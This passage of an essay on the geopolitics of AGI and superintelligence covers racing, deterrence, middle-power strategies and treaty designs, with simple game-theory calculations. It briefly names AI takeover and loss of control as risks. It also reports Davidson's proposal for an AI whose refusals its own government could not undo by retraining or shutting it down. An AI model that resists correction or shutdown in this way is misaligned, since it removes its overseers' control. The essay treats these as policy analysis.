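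The three approaches overlap, and a government will want some of each, but it can't pursue all three fully. A data centre can't be both impregnable and exposed enough to reassure rivals. Its location also involves a choice. Mueller observes that placing likely targets near civilians can make a threat of retaliation more believable, since an attack would be more likely to escalate, while Delaney would put data centres in remote places to make escalation less likely. Some measures avoid these conflicts. The ability to identify an attacker supports punishment without threatening anyone who doesn't attack, and spare capacity protects a project without making it a better weapon.

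Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army, because rivals respond to what they believe. President Trump has done nearly the opposite, claiming in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Large claims help AI companies attract investment, and Mueller concedes that the government has comparatively little influence on the discussion.

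### Would a faster race be safer?

All of these measures take time to set up. The political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether more time before AGI arrives would make war less likely.

Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster move to AGI would shorten the dangerous period before it. AGI could then help governments avoid misunderstandings by simulating how a rival would react to actions such as a blockade or sanctions. She assumes moderate transparency throughout, meaning that key governments and companies could observe test results and the scale of training,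 though not every detail of a model.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Competing companies are already shortening their safety work. Outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. The three leading American developers all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Brundage also expects fast progress to make a pre-emptive war more likely, because a state could decide within weeks that its last chance to act was passing. The Cold War rivals, by contrast, had decades to develop the ideas, hotlines and treaties that eventually made their rivalry more stable.

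Which of the two claims holds depends on how much a faster race raises the yearly risk of war. If the uncertain period lasts 15 years with a 2 percent risk of war each year, the total risk is $1 - 0.98^{15}$, or about 26 percent. If a faster race cuts the period to five years without changing the yearly risk, the total falls to about 10 percent, and Kreps is right. If the faster race also triples the yearly risk to 6 percent, the total is about 27 percent, no lower than before.

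Much depends on how haste affects transparency, as the volume's editors say. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A government that thinks it is months from a decisive advantage has the strongest reason to conceal it, which counts against her view. Her proposal also looks less relevant if the uncertain period is already short. She put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AGI within a decade. On such a schedule, a government could do little to shorten the wait. Better ways for each side to observe the other's projects would help whichever of the two is right.

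## The choices open to middle powers

Few middle powers could practise deterrence alone. Some have nuclear weapons, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that they could hardly make a believable nuclear threat against a superpower's AI research, because the trigger would be vague and there would be no mild first step. Middle powers have four other options: join a superpower, bargain with one while it still needs them, build a frontier model together, or organise enough countries to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

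### Joining a superpower

A country that joins a superpower offers that superpower's AI companies public data, energy or preferential treatment, and hopes to get advanced models and new data centres in return. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), by the London think tank Chatham House, gives the strongest argument for this. The next big advance in AI's ability to attack computers will probably come from the United States or China, so close access to one of them is a form of protection.

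Chatham House regards the United Arab Emirates as a model for other middle powers. The Emirates gave up on full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. They had money, energy and a useful location to bargain with. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is less impressed. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that persuading Washington to allow the chips to be exported was already difficult, and that the Emirates could not have asked for much more.

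Joining is a much bigger gamble if the patron is trying to build superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war along the way, and then respects the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer protect itself. If each condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 41 percent.

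A middle power that sides with a superpower faces poor odds, but a neutral country would also suffer from a war or an uncontrolled superintelligence. If neither happens, the outcome for a country depends on how the winner treats allies, neutral countries and opponents. Suppose a country has a 70 percent chance of keeping its sovereignty if it sides with the winner, 40 percent if it stays neutral and 10 percent if it sides with the loser. Joining a superpower that has a 70 percent chance of winning then gives it a 52 percent chance overall, compared with 40 percent for neutrality. If the superpowers are evenly matched, joining one also gives it 40 percent. Joining can therefore be reasonable for a country that has a likely winner to join and expects that winner to reward loyalty.

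The main weakness of relying on a patron is that the ally cannot enforce anything, and the patron can cut it off long before superintelligence exists. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and released it only to a list of approved users. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the first list included no companies or governments outside the United States. News Times' *No Longer a Fable, Not a Myth Either* (2026) reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend non-US persons' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly work out who was still eligible, so it switched both models off for all customers.

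### Bargaining while the superpower needs help

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks allies should attach conditions to their help. He proposes a two-stage plan for liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The plan assumes that either the United States or China could build superintelligence first, and that either could win an industrial explosion afterwards. The United States therefore needs its allies' chips, factories and diplomatic support. Like C in the earlier example, the allies can demand a lot in return as long as they have not committed themselves.

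In the first stage, the allies would keep as much economic and military power as they can, mainly by securing access to frontier AI. Davidson wants their companies to be able to buy it on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces to have access comparable to the US military's. He thinks this access might keep them economically important indefinitely, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States.

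Suppose that competition among AI companies leaves 80 percent of the gains from AI with the owners of these other inputs, and that 60 percent of those inputs are outside the United States. Other countries then get 48 percent of the gains, even if every AI company is American. If the AI companies instead kept 80 percent of the gains, other countries would get only 12 percent.

Allies could make their access more secure by hosting data centres, buying shares in AI companies, and becoming such large customers that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. They could also support American foreign policy. But Davidson thinks they need an alternative to relying on American goodwill, and he sees China as the only one. He thinks that if the United States refused them access and China offered it, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

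An ally's threat to side with China is hard to believe, and Davidson admits it is far outside what governments would consider today. It is least believable from Taiwan, which has the most to fear from China. An ally that did switch would depend on promises from Beijing that it could not enforce either. A milder alternative is to use Chinese models without changing sides. In April 2026, DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights, which ORF Middle East describes as part of a Chinese counter-offer after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep using it, whatever Beijing later decides, although it may not match the best American one.

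The second stage is a fallback in case the United States pulls far ahead anyway. The allies would demand a slowdown. Because that would only delay the danger, they would also demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Under this arrangement, the United States could still become much richer than everyone else. Patell and Guest proposed writing a similar refusal into model specifications, but Davidson wants one that the US government could not undo by retraining the system, replacing it or destroying its data centres.

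Davidson concedes that this would amount to permanently handing political and military power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane. Outsiders would also struggle to verify it, because they would have to judge who would win a conflict between the AI and the people trying to disable it, as well as inspect how developers trained the system. He expects any such handover to be gradual and wants allies to start now with smaller demands, such as seeing the specifications of the powerful models the US government uses.

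Leicht also recommends early bargaining, but he puts more emphasis on becoming useful. When intelligence becomes cheap, whatever else limits production becomes more valuable. For example, a vaccine designed by AI still has to be made in a factory. He advises each middle power to find a sector outside AI that better AI will depend on to have effects in the real world. Examples are the chip supply chain in the Netherlands and Taiwan, robotics in South Korea and Japan, and the large manufacturing industries of Germany and Japan. He argues that governments should modernise these sectors so they can use better AI immediately, and buy only enough domestic compute to run essential models.

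Leicht argues that AI multiplies the capacity a country already has, so allies with factories are valuable even to the country with the best AI. In the earlier two-country example, country A had 100 units of industry and country B had 200. To match B's output, A would need AI that multiplies production twice as much as B's does. If A's allies contributed another 60 units, A's AI would need to multiply production only 1.25 times as much as B's. The plan would also win political support more easily than a national AI project, since it helps established industries and would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations. Its main weakness is that the United States could use AI to build the same industries at home.

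In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht added a way to secure the access this requires. A country would offer AI companies a site where they could build a large data centre within one to two years. In return, the companies would promise to sell that country any model they sell in the United States. He prefers deals with companies because the US government tends to bring unrelated disputes into negotiations, as it did when it raised food safety standards in talks over a technology agreement with Britain. If Washington later restricted access, Anthropic or Nvidia would have a financial reason to lobby for an exemption. But companies can back out too. OpenAI partly withdrew from its British data-centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

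Leicht doesn't think the Fable episode counts against such deals, because Americans lost access as well. This argument is only half convincing, because by News Times' account the order applied to non-US persons, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its foreign customers. A company with better identity checks could have cut off foreigners alone. Leicht himself thinks that hosting data centres would not be enough for models with serious security risks, and that allied companies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China.

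### Who holds a chokepoint, and for how long

Control of a chokepoint gives a government bargaining power if the buyer cannot soon replace the input and the government can withstand retaliation. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* names Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as countries that could delay a superpower's AI programme. Japan has a weaker claim to a place on that list.

| Country | What it could withhold | What weakens the threat |
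|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | The machines contain American parts, and the country relies on American protection |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips and chip packaging | It needs American help against China, and TSMC is building plants abroad |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung | Micron, an American company, also makes it |
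| Japan | Silicon wafers and photoresists | Its firms are major suppliers but not the only ones |

Some cut-offs would also take effect faster than others. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, American data-centre construction would suffer almost at once. If the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the machines they have, and the cut-off would mainly affect new factories. Countries with good general manufacturing, such as Germany or Italy, have something to offer in a bargain but could not stop anyone's AI programme.

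*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects superpowers to replace these suppliers within "a handful of years". Leicht, on the other hand, expects the inputs to become more valuable as AI improves. Both can be right. Suppose the United States needs $T$ years to build its own supply and starts now, and that going without the input costs it $V_t$ a year by year $t$. Ignoring further growth in that cost during the cut-off, a cut-off in year $t$ costs

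$$(T-t)\,V_t.$$

If $T$ is five years, the cost depends heavily on how fast AI becomes more valuable:

| Year of the cut-off | Total cost if the yearly cost stays at 1 | Total cost if the yearly cost starts at 1 and doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the supplier should bargain immediately. In the second, its threat becomes stronger for several years and then suddenly becomes worthless. Waiting for better terms would be dangerous, because no supplier knows exactly when the replacement will be ready, and better AI might make it ready sooner. A summary of Leicht's appearance on the High Variance podcast says the time left to act may be in the "low single-digit years".

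Even an early bargain has to hold after the chokepoint is gone, so Davidson suggests that allies eventually demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A kill switch would serve the same purpose as the chips that Patell and Guest propose holding in escrow abroad. But the United States would be very unlikely to agree to one unless it still badly needed the allies, and an ally could trigger it by mistake.

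### Building a frontier model together

Middle powers would need fewer promises if they had a frontier model of their own. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that they share the cost of one. (The first author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who criticised MAIM.) They argue for sharing because training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Countries could therefore split the large training cost and each pay for their own use.

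The project would have a few central research sites and use data centres in the member countries. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion to what they put in. Member governments would oversee the project, but its managers could make most decisions without waiting for all members to agree. Abecassis and colleagues cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, though they accept that an AI project would have to move faster.

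They projected the cost of the largest single training run and the largest single computing cluster by extending past growth rates:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could easily afford these amounts, but staying at the frontier costs far more, because a developer needs many experiments and several large runs for each generation of models. The projections may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Amodei had expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

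American spending on AI is far larger than the European Union's. The EU has committed more than €20 billion, spread over several years, to the AI infrastructure that the project would use. When Abecassis and colleagues wrote, American companies expected to spend over $300 billion in 2025 alone, and Chinese spending was close to $100 billion. The researchers measured existing compute in units of Nvidia's H100 chip and counted 1,079,000 in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together. Five planned European "gigafactories" would each add at least 100,000 chips by 2027, a large increase for Europe but together only about half of the American total for October 2025.

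Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project doesn't have to match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the best models with much less money. The project could also concentrate on new methods and on reliability, which matters more in hospitals and governments than in commercial chatbots. And it could attract researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates how easy recruitment would be, because it includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return.

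*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his interview, gives a much higher estimate of roughly $500 billion over four years for a true frontier project, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Leicht thinks the project would need around 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, six times the minimum planned for the five gigafactories. Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could together afford this, but he doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share without a business case, and he expects the project not to happen.

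Leicht still considers it the only complete protection. The cheaper alternative is to wait for companies to release open models. He estimates that these are about four months behind the frontier and expects the gap to widen, partly because open-model developers learn from the best models and will have less access to them. If a few months' lead matters as much as he fears, a country using a slightly older model would keep falling further behind.

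The project's main weakness is that it would depend on the United States for chips and probably, at first, for the AI agents that now do much of the programming at frontier developers. Washington could refuse to supply either. It could also impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence, which would hurt European countries that rely on that intelligence for Ukraine's defence. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold ASML's machines or South Korean memory in response. But he expects South Korea, Japan and Britain to prefer their own arrangements with Washington, so the project would probably have to start with Canada and part of Europe. That group would have only one of the three strongest chokepoints in the table, the Dutch one.

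### Blocking superintelligence

Middle powers could use the same bargaining power to prevent superintelligence altogether. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed an agreement that could begin without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Before that, countries could declare their support without taking on the full burden or immediately antagonising a superpower. A small group of rich countries could not meet the population requirement. The European Union has only about 6 percent of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other populous members.

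Members would ban dangerous research at home and accept inspections. For the inspection rules, the proposal points to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. Towards non-members, the agreement would work in three steps:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
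2. If a country crosses agreed red lines in its AI research, all members impose penalties together. These start with tighter export controls and targeted sanctions and can end in complete economic isolation.
3. In extreme cases, members may claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.

The third step is a very broad reading of self-defence, since the researchers need not intend to attack anyone. Acting together is supposed to spread any retaliation over all the members. As the coalition grows, countries lose more by staying outside. Eventually one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then face the rest of the world alone. The strongest argument for the plan is that it alone among the four strategies tries to remove the danger of extinction, which middle powers would otherwise share but could not control.

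One objection is that the United States could pressure coalition members one at a time and make leaving early attractive. Alex Amadori, who worked on the proposal, called this a good point that the first version had not addressed. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also thinks the coalition needs governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. Leaders would be hard to tempt if they believed that superintelligence, even in the best case, would end their country's independence.

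Conviction helps less than this suggests. Let $b$ be what a member gains by accepting the American offer, including the threats it escapes, and $P$ the penalty for leaving. Let $D$ be the loss it expects if someone builds superintelligence, and $\delta$ the amount by which its own departure makes that more likely. It stays if

$$P + \delta D \ge b.$$

Suppose $D$ is 1,000 and one small member's departure raises the risk by half a percentage point. Then $\delta D$ is only 5, and an offer worth 20 would win the member over unless the penalty was at least 15. A small country can therefore be very afraid of superintelligence and still leave, because its membership has so little effect on the risk. The Netherlands or Taiwan would have a much larger $\delta$ and more reason to stay, but the United States would also offer them the most. The remaining members impose the penalty, so it becomes weaker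 with every departure.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan an impossible sell because it gives members no way to back out and rewards those who defect. He thinks governments with strained budgets will not use their limited influence on a global cause. But he warns that if the next few years go badly enough for middle powers, some might use their position in the chip supply chain to halt AI development, even though doing so would be economic suicide.

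Governments are most likely to accept such costs once AI is visibly dangerous, but by then it might be too late. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was only two to five years away, they might tolerate enormous economic damage to get it. Amadori accepts this and says the harsher measures are included for that reason. He would be surprised if a coalition formed quickly enough never to need any of its penalties.

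## The case for restraint or a joint project among rivals

The plan to block superintelligence relies on outsiders to pressure the United States and China. Supporters of restraint think the two superpowers have their own reasons to hold back. They argue that a country that rushes to build superintelligence endangers itself even if it wins, so rivals would do better to agree on limits they can verify or to build the most powerful systems together.

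### Why a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of people who want to race. They think a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if governments know this and put their own survival first. Without defending these assumptions, they argue that anyone who makes them should also expect a race to bring war, loss of control and the end of democratic government.

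War is likely because, as the supporters of MAIM also argue, a rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished, hoping to keep the fighting limited. The leader would be safe if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It would also be safe if it could hide the project, but huge data centres, their energy use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide. The rival might hold back if it still expected to win, but only in a race so close that the leader had none of the spare time Amodei wants to spend on caution. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could no longer keep up by stealing research would have more reason to attack.

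A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, because other countries could keep up or intervene in time if progress were gradual. That speed also makes loss of control more likely, because it gives developers the least time to find ways of controlling each new system. A system that could defeat every army would endanger its own makers if it escaped their control.

Even if the winner kept control of its system, the few people in charge could use it against their fellow citizens as easily as against foreigners. Legislators and the public would have little chance to limit the power of a fast, secret project. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that supporters of a race want to protect.

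All of this assumes a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as Ding does, has less reason to fear these dangers or to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar case about AGI in *Against racing to AGI*. They count a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they list five: takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. The risks rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one risk has little reason to reject the others. If each had an independent probability of 4 percent, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent. Someone who dismissed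 two of them entirely would still put the chance at about 12 percent.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Many supporters of racing accept that a race is dangerous but consider it unavoidable. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma, in which a country wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one of two countries:

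| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$. Holding back is then better if

$$10p > 2p + (1-p), \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

On these numbers, the country needs to be only 11 percent confident that its rival will keep an agreement. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification (technical and institutional means of checking that the parties comply) could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

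The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the country would need to be 50 percent confident, and at 9.9 it would need to be 91 percent confident. Above 10, it would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman therefore have to show that a country would be in serious danger if it raced alone, as well as that a race between two countries would be terrible. Their arguments about loss of control and concentrated power apply to a lone racer, and their argument about war does too if the rival would rather attack than be overtaken.

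In their example, even a fairly cautious government would race. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. But if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, the United States would be safer holding back.

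Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the view they reject with a two-country example. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Suppose we add a chance $x$ that racing alone ends in catastrophe. A country that considers catastrophe no worse than losing the race (0) prefers mutual restraint once $x$ is above 25 percent. For a country that values catastrophe at −10, the threshold is about 7 percent. These thresholds are only illustrative, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, but they show why two governments with the same estimate of the risk could disagree about whether mutual restraint is better than racing alone.

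They concede that racing may still be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that a government can influence what its rival does. Writing in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun and warned that starting one would make others more likely to join.

### Models in which restraint is stable

Two models from 2026 examine when restraint would last without an outside enforcer. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose whether to pause or to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain it is that superintelligence can be built, and the harm from a catastrophe, $C$, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

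A simplified version shows the effect of $C$. Suppose the two states are equally strong, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races alone always finishes first. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory. A state therefore keeps to the pause if

$$0.5 \ge 0.85 - 0.15C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad C \ge 2.3.$$

Catastrophe has to be at least 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If some benefits spread to the loser, giving it 0.3, the threshold would fall to 1.3. But if the rival is certain to race, racing is better however large $C$ is, because the rival would otherwise win and bring the same 15 percent risk. The catastrophe term cancels out of the comparison, as it did for Tan's players.

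The full model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- In Trust, both prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it.
- In Preemption, both race, most often because they are nearly level.

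Pauses are more likely when the winner gains less and when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. Greater confidence that it is possible therefore encourages racing, unless governments also come to fear it more.

In this model, a state that "pauses" moves more slowly and takes full precautions, but it can still win. The model therefore applies more to a careful race than to a ban on anyone finishing.

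Roussel and colleagues admit there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but they think the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite statements by leading researchers and polls in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence about governments, which are the players in the model. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

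In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, between 0 and 1, and each company can develop its AI at any speed from 0 to 1. There is no danger while the leading AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk grows the further the AI gets ahead of safety research.

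Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a company's profits grow as its own AI improves, and $\beta$ the rate at which they shrink as its rival's improves. If both race at full speed, their profits grow at the rate $\alpha-\beta$. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$. The companies are therefore better off pacing together when the yearly risk of disaster in a race, $\lambda$, satisfies

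$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

If joint racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year and $g$ is 0.4, racing adds 6 percentage points of growth, so pacing is better for the pair if the risk is at least 6 percent a year. If the danger rises continuously, $\lambda$ is the constant risk that would reduce the value of the race by the same amount.

Each company could still gain by getting ahead. Under the pacing strategy, a company that falls behind races until it catches up. A defector's advantage is therefore temporary, and the danger it creates threatens its own profits. At low levels of risk, this isn't enough to deter defection, and the companies race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high levels, only pacing is stable.

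Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide its progress for some months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability, but they chose their precautions once and could not react to what a rival did. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic for a long contest in which governments can react, and it supports the case for transparency.

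The model's assumption that safety research advances at a fixed speed is more doubtful. Supporters of racing argue that slower AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers need highly capable AI systems to study and can later use them to do the research. If they are right, a pause would improve safety less than the model implies.

### What the rivals could sign

Katzke and Futerman favour a narrow treaty that bans projects to build superintelligence and leaves other AI alone. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that this problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is built into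 much of the economy and the armed forces. Ordinary AI has both features. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would have neither, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nothing would yet depend on its product.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a much stricter agreement, from which the middle-power plan takes its inspection rules. Its members would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, far fewer than the leading models already use. They would also track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fit in two ordinary servers. The limits are so low because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, which is also why the draft bans some research.

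A joint project would let development continue in one place. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which Katzke and Futerman cite, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution to develop advanced AI. Its members would support it collectively, share the benefits and prohibit such work everywhere else. The consortium proposed for middle powers, by contrast, would compete with American and Chinese developers. If the superpowers put their own compute into a joint project, neither would have to fear the other's, but they would have to agree on who runs the project and what it builds. The project's leaders would also hold the concentrated power that Katzke and Futerman fear in a national project.

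Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel" would require less of its members, since they would keep their own projects. Its common standards could make inspection easier by helping inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI. Members might punish a cheat by denying it chips or customers, as a commercial cartel shuts a rival out of a market. The penalty would be weakest against the largest members, who could most easily manage alone.

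| Design | Who joins | What members cap or pool | How they check | What a defector faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow treaty | The United States, China and anyone else able to compete | Ban on superintelligence projects | Satellites, whistleblowers, auditors, devices in chips | A renewed race and perhaps an attack |
| MIRI's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China | Caps on training; ban on some research | Chip tracking and monitored data centres | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |
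| Single consortium | Member states | All advanced AI development | Members enforce a ban on work elsewhere | Detailed rules still to be written |
| AI cartel | Leading states and companies | Common standards for military and civilian AI | Members police one another | Possible loss of chips or customers |
| Early sharing deal | Anyone who might win | Part of the future winnings | Little to check until someone wins | Loss of any assets held in escrow |

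### Sharing the prize before anyone has won

The last design in the table lets the race continue but reduces what is at stake. Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that companies promise early to share any profits above an extremely high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs a company very little when it signs, because it will almost certainly never earn that much.

States could make a similar deal while they don't know who will win. Suppose two states each have an even chance of winning a prize of 1, and each values a share $y$ of it at $\sqrt{y}$, so the first half is worth more to it than the second. The race is worth 0.5 to each, while a guaranteed half is worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, so both should sign. If one of them becomes the favourite, it will accept an equal split only while its chance of winning is below about 71 percent, so this deal is available only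 early on, before either state has too large a lead.

Optimism can prevent a deal even then. If each state thinks its own chance of winning is 75 percent, each will demand at least 56 percent of the prize ($0.75^2$), and no division can satisfy both.

A sharing deal also depends on the winner keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change their choices when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification instead. Verification wouldn't be enough for a sharing deal, because by the time inspectors saw that the winner had broken its promise, they might be unable to do anything about it. The deal would need something like the chips held abroad that Patell and Guest propose, in large enough quantities to matter after one side had won. Smaller promises, such as continued access to medicines or AI services, would be easier for a winner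 to keep and would still make losing less frightening. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, reducing the fear of losing helps to stabilise a pause.

### Cheating, lost leads and weak verification

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. It notes that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after campaigners called for a ban in October 2025. Supporters of restraint mostly agree that stopping alone would be a mistake, and they propose to stop only if the rival does.

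A joint stop would still hurt the leader more than its rival. If both countries may train models up to the same limit, the weaker one can keep working until it reaches that limit, and a 12-month lead disappears within about 12 months. The leader could ask for something in return, such as a larger share of a joint project. In the earlier example, an agreement among all three actors could hold only if Actor A received at least 57.6 percent of the prize. A leader that believes it is about to win will ask for much more.

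Katzke and Futerman are least convincing about cheating. They expect the size of a secret project's data centres to reveal it, but they acknowledge this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. Companies also use very large data centres for ordinary commercial models, so a satellite image can't show whether one is being used to work towards superintelligence. A narrow treaty would therefore have to regulate the most advanced commercial AI, where military and civilian uses are hardest to separate. MIRI's draft avoids much of this problem by setting its limits very low, but governments would have to give up far more.

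Very fast progress would also make cheating more attractive. A small project could become decisive within months, so inspectors would have to find it early, and each month of concealment would gain the cheater more. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the cheater would face all the dangers of racing alone. This would deter a government that took the danger of losing control seriously, but not one that trusted its own engineers to keep control.

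Katzke and Futerman also disagree with other supporters of a ban about enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce a ban once leaders understand the danger. In practice, an unstated threat of sabotage would still back the treaty, so restraint might rely on some of the same deterrence as MAIM.

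### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI but have so far set no caps on it. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). In July, officials were planning to hold talks in September, the first on AI under this Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

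When President Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its new name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither passage mentions a limit on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

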